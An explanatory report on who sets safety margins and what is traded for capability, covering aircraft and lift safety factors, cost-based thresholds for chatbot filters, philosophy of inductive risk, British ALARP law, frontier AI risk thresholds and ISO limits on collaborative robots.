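# Who decides how much safety margin to give up for capability

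## What is a safety margin, and what is gained by cutting it?

A safety margin is the gap between how people let a system operate and the point at which they expect it to do harm. Engineers leave one in almost everything they build. A bridge can carry more than its posted weight limit, and a factory robot slows down before it comes close enough to hit someone. AI systems have margins too, though these can be harder to see. Examples are how many diseased eyes a screening device is allowed to miss and how many harmless questions a chatbot's filter turns away to stop a dangerous one.

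Keeping a safety margin usually reduces capability, meaning what a system can usefully do: its speed, reach, accuracy, range of tasks or availability to users. The slow robot, for example, packs fewer boxes. So someone has to choose how much margin to keep, and someone may later choose to keep less, which this report calls a relaxation. Regulators, manufacturers, hospitals and AI companies all make such choices, in very different ways. Structural engineering is a good place to start because its margins are stated as numbers.

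### Aircraft and lifts

Engineers measure a safety margin with the safety factor, which is the load at which a structure fails divided by the maximum load the rules permit. A hook that breaks at two tonnes and is allowed to carry one has a safety factor of 2.

The US Code of Federal Regulations sets the factor of safety for large passenger aircraft at 1.5. Designers work out the limit load, which is the largest load they expect the aircraft to meet in service, and multiply it by 1.5 to get the ultimate load. The structure must carry the limit load without harmful permanent bending, and the ultimate load for at least three seconds without failing.

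Ropes that lift people have much larger safety margins. For passenger hoists on building sites, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Helicopters, Hoists, Elevators, and Conveyors* (2022) requires a safety factor of at least 7.60 when the rope moves at 50 feet per minute, rising to 10.70 at 600 feet per minute. For lifts in buildings, Elevator World's *Suspension Means for Lifts* gives minimums of 12 where more than two ropes hold the car and 16 where only two do.

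The comparison makes the lift's margin look somewhat larger than it is. The aircraft's factor is applied to the worst load its designers expect, including storms, while the lift's is applied to a much gentler one. *On the Safety Factor of Suspension Ropes*, by Shen, Shen and colleagues, points out that the European standard uses the force in the rope while the car stands still at the lowest landing, and that the true factor can fall below the required minimum elsewhere. Some of the lift's factor of 12 therefore covers ordinary use, though the gap between the two is still large.

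Aircraft have smaller safety margins than lift ropes mainly because of weight. A building can easily carry a thicker rope, but every extra kilogram of wing means one kilogram less of passengers or fuel. *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, by the NASA engineers Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, describes the aircraft factor as a reserve against unexpected loads that doesn't add a prohibitive amount of weight. The engineers found no calculation behind the figure of 1.5. The nominal factor was 2.0 in the early 1920s. The US Air Corps wrote 1.5 into its requirements in 1930, at first only for tails, and engineers could see that aircraft with an implied factor of 1.5 were flying safely.

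Zipay and colleagues list the belief that a further cut would "save a lot of weight" among the misconceptions of their trade. Going from 1.5 to 1.4 saves about 4% of structural weight, and going to 1.25 saves about 10.5%, by a formula fitted to aluminium aircraft built between 1930 and 1950. To show the added risk, they use a deliberately simple model in which loads follow a bell curve and the structure breaks at exactly its ultimate load. If the limit load is assumed to lie three standard deviations from the mean, the chance that any one load event breaks the aircraft is about 3.4 in a million at a factor of 1.5, 13 in a million at 1.4 and 88 in a million at 1.25. These are not real accident rates, but they show that risk grows much faster than the weight saving, with a factor of 1.25 carrying about 26 times the risk of 1.5.

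Aircraft makers compensate for their already thin safety margin with testing and inspection. The Code of Federal Regulations lets them rely on calculation only for kinds of structure where experience has shown the method to be reliable; otherwise they must test. According to *Proof of Structure* (2014), guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a new kind of structure normally calls for tests up to ultimate load, which often leave the specimen permanently bent. Margins also shrink as aircraft age. In the Federal Register (1998), the FAA set out a requirement for enough full-scale fatigue testing to rule out widespread cracking within an aircraft's design life. For smaller aeroplanes, the Code of Federal Regulations requires inspections or other procedures to prevent "extended periods of operation with reduced safety margins". Equipment with a large margin still needs checking.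 Building-site hoists, which have a safety factor of 7.60 or more, must be inspected and tested at least every three months.

### Choosing a threshold

Some AI systems have the same kind of physical margin, such as the distance a robot keeps from a person. But many AI systems classify cases as dangerous or safe, and a classifier has no breaking load to stay below. It always makes some mistakes, and its margin is how strongly its operators prefer false alarms to missed dangers.

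A chatbot's filter might score each request by how dangerous it looks and block those that score above a set value, called the operating threshold. A false positive is a harmless request that the filter blocks, and a false negative, or miss, is a harmful one that it lets through. Lowering the threshold makes the filter more cautious, so it misses fewer harmful requests but blocks more harmless ones. Residual risk is the danger that remains after the filter and all other protective measures have been applied.

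Where should the threshold go? Suppose that a request has probability *p* of being harmful, that a false positive costs C_FP and a miss costs C_FN, and that correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking the request goes wrong only if it was harmless, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Letting it through goes wrong only if it was harmful, so the expected cost of that is *p* × C_FN. Blocking is cheaper when

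(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN

and collecting the terms in *p* gives the rule: block when

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a general version that also allows correct decisions to carry costs.

Let a false positive cost 1 and a miss 999. The threshold is then 1/1,000, and the filter should block anything with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Now let somebody decide that a miss is really worth 9,999. The threshold drops to 0.01%. The filter and the traffic are the same as before, and only the judgement of how bad a miss would be has moved. An engineer can measure how often a filter errs, but C_FN is partly a moral and political quantity, and a company that publishes a threshold without it has left out the most contestable input. (Some industries come at the problem from the other side, with numerical limits on acceptable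 risk.)

C_FP deserves the same scrutiny, because excess caution also does harm. In Elkan's example, a bank refuses a legitimate card payment and annoys the customer, which Elkan counts as a $20 cost. The harm can be much greater. A filter that refuses a nurse's question about an overdose may delay treatment, and a screening device kept off the market until it is nearly perfect leaves patients with whatever they had before, which may be no screening. These losses are easy to overlook because they are good things that did not happen. The best threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so if C_FP is 10 instead of 1 and the cost of a miss stays at 9,999, the threshold goes back up to about 0.1%.

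The rule also works only if the detector's score is a true probability, and often it isn't. Elkan notes that some common classifiers rank cases well but give probabilities that are far too extreme, and recommends finding the threshold by experiment. The probability also depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose developers calibrate a filter on test data in which half the requests are harmful, then use it where 10 in 100,000 are. By Elkan's correction for changed base rates, a request that scored 99% on the test data has only about a 1% chance of being harmful in real use. Copying a threshold from one setting to the other can therefore greatly change the degree of caution without anyone having decided to change it.

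### A relaxation or a better detector

Companies like to announce that a system now blocks fewer harmless requests. Two quite different changes can lie behind the announcement.

In a hypothetical set of 100,000 requests, 10 are harmful. A filter catches 9 of them and wrongly blocks 5,000 harmless requests. Its developers could raise the threshold for blocking, so that the filter wrongly blocks only 1,000 requests but catches only 7 harmful ones. Or they could build a better detector that wrongly blocks 1,000 and still catches 9. They could truthfully report 80% fewer wrong blocks in either case, but only raising the threshold relaxes the safety margin, because the filter then catches fewer harmful requests.

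| | Harmful requests caught | Missed | Harmless requests blocked | Total cost if a miss costs 999 | Total cost if a miss costs 9,999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 9 | 1 | 5,000 | 5,999 | 14,999 |
| Threshold raised | 7 | 3 | 1,000 | 3,997 | 30,997 |
| Better detector | 9 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,999 | 10,999 |

The better detector is preferable at both values of C_FN, the weight given to a miss relative to a wrong block, but whether the relaxation was a good idea depends on which value is right. Raising the threshold released 4,002 requests, 2 of them harmful, a rate of 0.05%. If a miss is 999 times as bad as a wrong block, that rate is below the matching threshold of 0.1%, so the original filter was too cautious and the relaxation was right. If a miss is 9,999 times as bad, the rate is above the matching threshold of 0.01%, and the same relaxation doubles the total weighted error.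 The break-even point is a miss as bad as 2,000 wrong blocks. A relaxation may therefore be sensible, but unlike a better detector, it can't be justified without an argument about how bad a miss is.

*Cost Curves* (2006) describes a standard way to picture this, the ROC plot, which puts the share of harmless cases wrongly flagged on the horizontal axis and the share of harmful cases caught on the vertical axis. Each detector has its own curve, and changing its threshold moves it along that curve. The original filter flags 5% of harmless cases and catches 90% of harmful ones. Raising its threshold moves it down its curve to 1% and 70%, while the better detector, at 1% and 90%, is on a higher curve. To tell which change a company made, a reader needs both rates from before and after the change.

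The share of harmful requests a filter catches is harder to measure than the share of harmless requests it blocks. With only 10 harmful requests in the sample, the difference between catching 9 and catching 7 could easily be luck, so testers need far more harmful examples than ordinary traffic supplies. The problem is worse in live use, because people complain when their harmless requests are blocked, while a missed harmful request may leave no trace. An update can also combine a better detector with a looser threshold, and the detector's improvement then hides the loss from the looser threshold.

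Aircraft designers face the same choice. Zipay and colleagues recommend tightening manufacturing tolerances or hand-picking stronger material before reducing the safety factor. Both save weight without reducing that factor, much as a better detector leaves the safety margin intact.

### Where the margin sits

The margins described so far are in the design, such as the thickness of a wing, the force a robot may use or the threshold of a filter. People also hold margin in the evidence, as a buffer between what the tests show and the level they consider dangerous. Under FAA guidance, for example, a manufacturer that relies on tests alone for a metal part with no second path to carry the flight load can multiply the test loads by 1.15, because the next part off the line may be weaker than the one tested. The part then has to survive about 1.73 times the limit load. The Code of Federal Regulations'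 *Special factors* similarly requires extra strength in the design wherever a part's strength is uncertain, likely to deteriorate or variable. An AI developer who believes that a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80 on some test could likewise bring in stronger safeguards at 60, in case the testers failed to draw out everything the model can do.

The process can also include safety margin, such as time to look at results, a second review, or a release to a few hundred users before a release to millions. Cutting a review from six weeks to one reduces this margin without changing any threshold or test score, so an outsider who watches only the system's settings will miss the change.

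Engineers trade one kind of margin for another. Many spacecraft use a safety factor of 1.4 instead of 1.5 to save weight. NASA offset the cut with flight restrictions during re-entry, launch-day software updates to control loads during ascent, and instruments to check structural models against real flights. Aviation rules now include some of these trades. If an aircraft keeps flying with a failed system that affects its structure, the Code of Federal Regulations has, since 2024, based the safety factor on the probability of being in that condition. The crew must get a warning if the factor drops below 1.25.

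Such trades can also go wrong. Some spacecraft engineers came to treat a factor of 2.0 as permission to skip structural tests. Zipay and colleagues reject this because the factor covers loads beyond the expected maximum, but not a faulty analysis or a badly designed part, which a test would reveal. They trace the 1.4 factor to a study for a single booster, the one for the X-20 Dyna-Soar spaceplane, which paired it with a separate 10% reserve against permanent bending. NASA's programmes later accepted the 1.4 without the reserve.

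## Can engineers settle how much margin is enough?

Engineers can measure how often a filter errs and estimate how often a wing will break, but it is harder to say whether those rates are low enough. Since the 1950s, philosophers of science have argued over whether technical experts have to make moral judgements to answer that question or can leave it to somebody else.

### The argument from inductive risk

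Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists must make moral judgements as part of their work, because that work includes accepting and rejecting hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical matter. In Rudner's example, we would want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

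"This robot is safe to work beside people" is a hypothesis of the same kind. Suppose testers run the robot for 3,000 hours and nobody gets hurt. If the true rate were one injury per 1,000 hours, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no injuries in the test. That chance may be acceptable if the likely injury is a bruised hand, but hardly if it is a fractured skull. The engineer can't determine from the test data which standard to use.

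Engineers could report a probability and let others decide what to do about it. Jeffrey (1956) defended this division of labour in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* with the example of a batch of polio vaccine. A doctor deciding whether to give it to a child should demand more certainty that it is free of live virus than a vet deciding whether to give it to a pet monkey. Any single standard a scientist used to declare the batch free of live virus would be wrong for one of them, but if the scientist reports the probability, each can apply their own standard.

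Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 95% is accepting the hypothesis that it is 95%, and must also decide that the evidence for that hypothesis is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses. But he considered the objection one of the weightiest against the view and conceded that such difficulties might be fatal to it.

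Douglas (2000) gave a more practical answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, arguing that experts make value judgments long before they have a probability to report. In a study published in 1978, Dow Chemical toxicologists gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years, and pathologists then checked slides of the rats' livers for tumours. A pathologist re-read the same slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and seven more did so for the paper industry in 1990. The tumour count changed each time. The seven could not agree on how to classify some growths, so they voted. After their count, Maine relaxed its dioxin rules.

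A pathologist can make dioxin look safer than it is by calling every borderline growth harmless, or more dangerous by calling them all cancerous. Hiding which rats received dioxin normally spreads such errors evenly across dosed and undosed animals, but it could not fully work here because the higher doses had visibly damaged the liver in other ways. With 50 rats at each dose, the study also could not have detected a 1% rise in cancer. Larger studies are expensive; Douglas cites a cost of roughly $3 million for a two-year study of only 200 rats.

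Jeffrey's division of labour is still worth keeping, within limits. A regulator who receives a probability and a record of how the testers treated borderline cases can redo the calculation with stricter choices, which is impossible with only the word "safe". But the record will never be complete, and Steele concludes in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that scientists who advise governments have to make value judgements for practical reasons. General-purpose AI makes Jeffrey's vaccine problem worse, because one model may draft emails for one customer and answer medical questions for another.

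### Ways of fixing an acceptable level

One way to judge how much risk is acceptable is to look at the risks society has accepted in the past. Starr proposed this method, called revealed preference, in *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969). It assumes that society reaches an acceptable balance of benefit and accidental death by trial, error and correction. Its best-known result was that people accept risks they choose, such as skiing, at roughly 1,000 times the level they accept for risks imposed on them. The method's weakness is that people may put up with a risk because they don't know about it or can't escape it.

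Psychologists responded in 1978 by asking people directly, a method called expressed preference. How much dread a hazard inspired and how uncertain it seemed explained most of how people rated technologies. A repeat with US residents almost 40 years later found practically the same ranking. Surveys can therefore pick up concerns that a death count leaves out, but respondents can say that everything should be safer without having to give anything up in return.

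Cost-benefit analysis puts an explicit price on safety. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* recommends it as a guide to how much society wants to spend on reducing risk when money is limited. Analysts need a monetary value for preventing a death, which they often derive from wages. The New Republic's *Your Money or Your Life* gives the standard American calculation. Workers who face an extra 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of death earn about $61 more. Among 100,000 such workers, one extra death is expected and the extra pay totals $6.1 million, so $6.1 million becomes the value of preventing one death.

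Workers with few other job offers may accept less than the risk is worth to them, which would make the figure too low. Thomas (2019) argues that the British equivalent has lost credibility, and prefers the J-value, which divides the cost of a safety measure by the most it would be reasonable to spend. Thomas calls this method "fully objective". It may well use better data, but deciding what is reasonable to spend is still a value judgement.

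A deeper objection concerns who gains and who loses. In *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, Keating (2018) compares cost-justified precaution with two other legal standards, safe precaution and feasible precaution. Keating appeals to the separateness of persons, the idea that slightly cheaper goods for a million people do not cancel out one person's death, even if the total benefits equal the total costs.

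### As low as reasonably practicable

British law favours safety when weighing it against cost. Employers must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, traces the test to a 1949 court case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. An employer may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Unlike in ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the employer has to justify leaving a measure out.

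HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) suggests numerical limits to accompany this test. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 would be unacceptable for all but exceptional groups of workers, and the limit would be 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. A yearly risk below 1 in a million would be broadly acceptable for either group. HSE calls risks between these levels "tolerable" rather than acceptable, meaning that society is willing to live with them to get the benefits, as long as someone controls them properly.

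HSE admits that the upper limits "rarely bite", partly because most British industries do much better. Its separate limit for large accidents is a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of an industrial site killing 50 or more people at once. That figure came from the chemical and fuel plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risks ministers judged just tolerable after improvements. Like the aircraft safety factor of 1.5, the limit was based on what people had already accepted.

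A worked example shows how much judgement the ALARP test leaves open. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), the British pipeline operators' copy of a draft summary of HSE's views, describes a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people, seriously injure 40 and slightly injure 200. The plant will run for 25 years. The checklist uses 2003 prices, but the table uses the current values from HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* and multiplies each by the number of people, the yearly probability and the 25 years.

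| Harm prevented | People | Value per person | Expected benefit over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £2,264,000 | £11,320 |
| Injury, 7 or more days off work | 40 | £45,600 | £456 |
| Injury, up to 6 days off work | 200 | £1,300 | £65 |
| Total | | | £11,841 |

These injury categories are only a rough match for the checklist's, and the sum ignores discounting, but deaths dominate the total anyway.

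Suppose a £60,000 safety system would remove the risk entirely. It costs about five times its expected benefit, so it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. Whether that cost is grossly disproportionate depends on the factor used. The checklist uses a factor of 10 for this plant because an explosion would be so severe, so the company would have to spend up to about £118,000 and must buy the system. But HSE also reports a rule of thumb of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. At a factor of 3, the limit is about £35,500 and the company could refuse. Two engineers who agree on every measurement can therefore reach opposite answers. HSE has no formula for choosing the factor, and the courts have given no authoritative guidance on it.

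The probability of an explosion is also uncertain. If it is three times what the analyst thought, the ceiling at a factor of 3 rises to about £106,600 and the company must buy the system. According to the checklist, inputs can be off by a factor of 3 or more, and narrowly failing the test is weak grounds for refusing. A company also cannot use such a calculation to avoid following established good practice, which settles most cases without any calculation.

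HSE does allow relaxations. If sound evidence shows that a hazard is less dangerous than people thought, inspectors should accept weaker controls, as long as the risk stays as low as reasonably practicable. An employer that has voluntarily gone beyond good practice may also return to it. Both relaxations depend on an agreed standard, which a new technology may not have.

### Who has the right to decide?

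Judged by knowledge alone, the maker of a system has the best claim to set its safety margin, because its engineers designed it, ran the tests and know which results worried them. But the maker also collects the profit from a thinner margin, while other people bear most of the harm. Of the £2,264,000 that HSE assigns to a workplace death, the employer pays £111,200, or about 5%. At the imaginary chemical plant, preventing the 20 deaths is worth £11,320 to society and £556 to the company. Damage to the plant and to the company's reputation would add to its incentive, but there's no reason to expect the total to match the value to society exactly.

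A regulator can consider everyone's losses, and it answers to the public through elected ministers. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, wrote in 1986 that public opinion "should underlie the evaluation of risk". His recommendation led HSE to publish its reasoning about tolerable nuclear risks so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond. But regulators usually depend on the maker for evidence. They can compare a new boiler with thousands of old ones, whereas for an unfamiliar technology they may have little except the company's own tests, which already reflect the company's judgements about borderline cases.

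The people exposed to a risk stand to lose the most and often never agreed to it. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has argued that adding up total risks and benefits overlooks this, because the people in danger may not be those who gain. Yet giving every exposed person a veto would stop almost everything, since even driving to work endangers strangers. Hansson proposes instead that a person may be exposed to a risk only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. The principle is attractive, but somebody still has to judge whether the system is fair, and the exposed people may disagree.

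Courts and insurers can let the maker choose the margin, with courts making it pay for harm afterwards and insurers charging it a premium in advance. A company that expects to pay for every injury has a reason to find the right margin itself. But payment can't compensate people who are killed, and the incentive is too weak when the damage could exceed the company's assets. Suppose a firm with £1 billion in assets runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing £10 billion of damage. The expected loss to society is £10 million, but the firm can lose at most its £1 billion, so its own expected loss is £1 million. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but insurers set premiums from past claims, and a new technology has few.

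Britain combines these claims. Employers propose controls, HSE judges them, ministers and Parliament set the terms, and a court supplied the test of gross disproportion. This arrangement works best where accidents happen often enough to be counted.

### Risk thresholds for frontier AI

Some researchers want a similar system for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung distinguish two kinds of limit. A capability threshold is an ability that calls for stronger safeguards, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. A risk threshold directly limits how likely a given level of harm may be. For instance, a model might be allowed to raise the yearly chance of a cyberattack costing a given sum by no more than a set number of percentage points.

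Risk thresholds are more principled, since people care about the probability and severity of harm. Such thresholds are also much harder to apply. Testers would need about 30,000 years of operation without a disaster to show, from that record alone and with 95% confidence, that disasters happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Developers replace frontier models within months, and an old model's record may be weak evidence about a more capable successor.

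Nuclear accidents are also too rare for engineers to measure their rate directly, so they estimate it by combining the failure rates of individual parts. This is harder with AI because failures may not be independent. Suppose a filter misses 1 dangerous request in 100, and a second monitor also misses 1 in 100. If their errors are unrelated, together they miss 1 in 10,000. But attackers look for tricks that fool both, in which case the two together could miss as many as 1 in 100.

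Where data is missing, researchers can ask experts for estimates. In a 2025 pilot study, Malcolm Murray and colleagues gave experts results from Cybench, a test of AI hacking skills, and asked them to estimate the probabilities of steps in a cyberattack. This exposes the assumptions used to estimate real harm from a test score, so others can challenge them. But researchers can't check the final number against a history of similar attacks, and experts who share a mistaken assumption will agree and still be wrong.

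The difficulty is older than AI. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had asked themselves the question in that form. If nobody can defend a probability, one option is the minimax rule, which is to choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Jeffrey thought this too pessimistic as a general policy. He granted that maximum caution is sometimes wise, but regretted that nobody had explained when. For AI, the rule would forbid releasing any model that might conceivably cause a catastrophe, unless withholding it could lead to something just as bad.

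Koessler and colleagues recommend a compromise in which companies define risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and for now rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. Deepika Raman and colleagues, in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), likewise advise aiming for "good, not perfect" thresholds while data are scarce. This is sensible as long as companies publish the reasoning that connects their capability thresholds to their risk thresholds. Otherwise a capability threshold looks like a technical test score, which hides the judgement about how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues think that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate bodies to set the risk thresholds, even though companies currently hold most of the evidence.

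## Who signs off how a robot moves near people?

Industrial robots are easier to judge than frontier AI because their makers and users have agreed on numerical safety limits. A firm that installs a robot can look up how far the robot must stay from a worker and how hard it may press on a worker's hand. Four parties set and follow these limits: a standards committee, the robot's manufacturer, the integrator and the employer. The integrator is the firm that adds the tools, sensors and software needed to make a bare robot arm a working installation.

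### From the committee to the factory floor

The main standard is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) updated in 2025. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* explains that Part 1 is for manufacturers and Part 2 is for integrators. The new edition also incorporates ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for collaborative robots, which work beside people without a fence.

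A manufacturer can't know how its customers will use a robot arm. The same model might hold a sponge in one factory and a knife in another. Part 1 puts very weak robots in a separate class that may have simpler safety controls, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions. But the danger depends on the whole installation, so Part 2 now explicitly covers the parts the robot handles, its intended use and the safeguards. The 2011 edition covered the robot and its tool but only implied the rest, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*.

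The integrator normally writes the risk assessment, which lists the ways the installation could hurt someone and the measures against each. ISO (2025) limits Part 2 to hazards from intended use and from misuse "reasonably foreseeable by the integrator", so the assessment depends heavily on the integrator's experience. A firm that has never seen a worker reach past a moving arm to free a jammed part may leave that hazard out, although an inspector or a court could later decide that the firm should have foreseen it.

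The committee's members have different interests. Robotiq's *How safety levels are decided for cobots*, a blog post by a robot parts supplier, notes that people disagree about what counts as a safe force, and that the committee's chair at the time worked for the robot maker ABB. German accident insurers, who pay when workers get hurt, funded much of the research behind the contact limits. Workers can't easily check the result, since ISO charges 227 Swiss francs for Part 2 alone.

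### Whose signature counts

In the European Union, a machine's manufacturer takes legal responsibility for its safety by signing a declaration of conformity. For a robot installation, the manufacturer is usually the integrator, because a robot arm alone is only "partly completed machinery". An employer that builds an installation for its own use also counts as the manufacturer. The risk assessment goes into the technical file supporting the declaration, and in most cases no outside body checks it before the robot starts work.

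The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, keeps this arrangement but makes it harder to relax a safety margin quietly. Anyone who substantially modifies a machine, even through software, takes on the manufacturer's duties. If an employer raises a robot's speed beyond what the integrator planned, and the higher risk calls for new guards or a different safety controller, the employer must reassess the risk and sign off on it. The regulation also requires an outside body to check safety functions that use machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It is less clear whether this covers a camera system that finished learning before it left the factory.

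American law puts most of the duty on the employer. The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm, and general rules on guarding machines also apply to robots. The federal regulator has no standard specifically for robots and doesn't approve installations in advance. ISO 10218 has a voluntary American version, R15.06, which inspectors can use as evidence that the industry recognised a hazard. An employer that wants a signed risk assessment from the integrator has to require it in the contract.

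### How far away the robot must stay

One way to let people near a moving robot is to make sure that it can always stop before they reach it. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) sets out the parts of the minimum distance in ISO/TS 15066:

S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + S_s + C + Z

Here v_h is the speed at which a person approaches and v_r is the robot's speed. T_r is the time the system takes to react, T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop, and S_s is the distance it travels while stopping. C allows for a hand or arm that gets past the sensor before it is detected, and Z allows for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

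In the table, a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and C and Z add up to 0.3 m. The robot stops in 0.3 seconds from 1 m/s and in 0.6 seconds from 2 m/s.

| | Robot at 1 m/s | Robot at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's approach, v_h × (T_r + T_s) | 0.64 m | 1.12 m |
| Robot's movement before it brakes, v_r × T_r | 0.10 m | 0.20 m |
| Robot's movement while braking, S_s | 0.15 m | 0.60 m |
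| Allowances, C + Z | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Minimum distance | 1.19 m | 2.22 m |

The integrator controls most of these inputs. It sets the robot's speed and chooses the tool, whose weight affects braking. The sensor determines most of the allowances and much of the reaction time. If a cheaper camera system took 0.3 seconds to react instead of 0.1, the slower robot would need another 0.52 m.

The committee, however, set the person's speed. It is 1.6 m/s, a walking speed from another standard, ISO 13855, unless the system measures how fast people are moving. Someone running at 3 m/s would cover 1.2 m before the slower robot had stopped, and could run into it despite the 1.19 m gap. So even an integrator that follows the formula exactly leaves some risk.

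Published calculations of the minimum distance between a robot and a person depend heavily on their inputs. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) calculates about 0.8 m for a small arm, the UR3, moving at 0.5 m/s. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* calculates only 0.236 m for the larger UR10e at 5 m/s. That figure leaves out sensor-dependent allowances, and its reaction time of 4 milliseconds covers only two cycles of the arm's own controller. It also assumes the arm stops in 0.1 seconds over 5 cm. An arm braking steadily from 5 m/s would travel 25 cm in that time, which alone would raise the minimum distance to about 0.44 m. An employer who sees only the final number can't see these omissions and assumptions.

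A better sensor can shorten the required distance without relaxing the safety requirement, much as a better detector lets a chatbot's filter block fewer harmless requests. Many factories use a light curtain, which stops the robot whenever someone crosses a line. If the system tracks people continuously, the robot can keep working with someone about 0.2 m away, according to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024). Engineers can also solve the formula for the highest safe speed at each distance, as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) does. With the inputs in the table, the robot could move at about 1.3 m/s when the person is 1.5 m away and 0.5 m/s at 0.8 m, and would have to stop before the distance fell to 0.46 m.

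### How hard it may touch someone

The other way is to let the robot touch people, but only gently. ISO/TS 15066 has limits on force and pressure for each part of the body, and integrators can convert a force limit into a speed limit. If body tissue behaves like a spring, then

v_max = F_max / √(k × m)

where F_max is the force limit, k is the stiffness of that part of the body, and m combines the effective masses of the robot and the body part (1/m = 1/m_robot + 1/m_body). Suppose the moving part of a robot has an effective mass of 20 kg and a person's arm 5 kg, so that m is 4 kg. With a stiffness of 40,000 newtons per metre and a limit of 200 newtons (N), roughly the weight of 20 kg, the robot may move at 0.5 m/s. The permitted speed rises in proportion to the force limit, so the people who choose that limit largely decide how productive the robot can be.

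The pressure limits come from a study at the University Medical Center in Mainz. Muttray, Melia and colleagues (2014, *Kollaborierende Roboter*) tested 100 healthy volunteers aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 worked in metal firms. A machine slowly pressed a small, square plunger with rounded edges against 29 places on the body, three times each, and the volunteers pushed a button when the pressure began to hurt. Their thresholds varied widely. The median was 58 N at the fingertip and 15 N at the chewing muscle, where a tenth of the volunteers felt pain at 9 N or less and another tenth only at 26 N or more.

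Muttray and colleagues left the choice of limits to the ISO committee. The pressure limits correspond to the 75th percentile of the volunteers, according to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022). About three-quarters of the volunteers would therefore already have felt pain at the limit, though a worker might assume that a pain-based limit protects almost everyone from pain. At the chewing muscle, the limit is 110 N/cm², while the median volunteer felt pain at 66 N/cm² and the most sensitive tenth at 34 N/cm² or less. A limit that protected 90% of the volunteers from pain would have been about a third as high, and robots would have had to move more slowly. The committee could not determine from the measurements which percentile to use.

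The force limits had weaker support. Behrens and colleagues report that ISO estimated its limits for blunt contact and impacts from earlier literature and regarded them as preliminary. Behrens's team therefore ran its own tests on 112 people, with a similar plunger for clamping and a pendulum for impacts. The table compares the team's proposed clamping limits, also at the 75th percentile, with the ISO/TS 15066 limits listed in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2022).

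| Place on the body | Force limit in ISO/TS 15066 | Force limit proposed by Behrens and colleagues | Pressure limit in ISO/TS 15066 | Pressure limit proposed by Behrens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 130 N | 110 N | 130 N/cm² | 110 N/cm² |
| Chewing muscle | 65 N | 40 N | 110 N/cm² | 40 N/cm² |
| Breastbone | 140 N | 80 N | 120 N/cm² | 50 N/cm² |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 60 N | 140 N/cm² | 50 N/cm² |
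| Fingertip | 140 N | 150 N | 270 N/cm² | 70 N/cm² |
| Thigh | 220 N | 140 N | 250 N/cm² | 70 N/cm² |

Most of the proposals are stricter than the current ISO limits, especially for pressure. The proposed pressure limits are based on only 11 people, and both research teams had to estimate the pressure at the plunger's corners, where their sensor film didn't reach. But Han and colleagues, who tested 40 young men, also found that pain began below the ISO limits at nearly every place they tested. The current limits probably allow more pain than their name suggests.

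### Why pain and not injury?

German accident insurers previously set a looser limit. Their 2011 recommendations ruled out bleeding wounds, fractures and other lasting damage to the skeleton, but not pain. ISO/TS 15066 treats any unintended contact as a hazard and allows no injury, even a slight one. Pain is a convenient warning sign because it normally starts well before injury does, and researchers can measure it in volunteers without harming them. Tests on corpses and animals, by contrast, usually involve much more violent loads.

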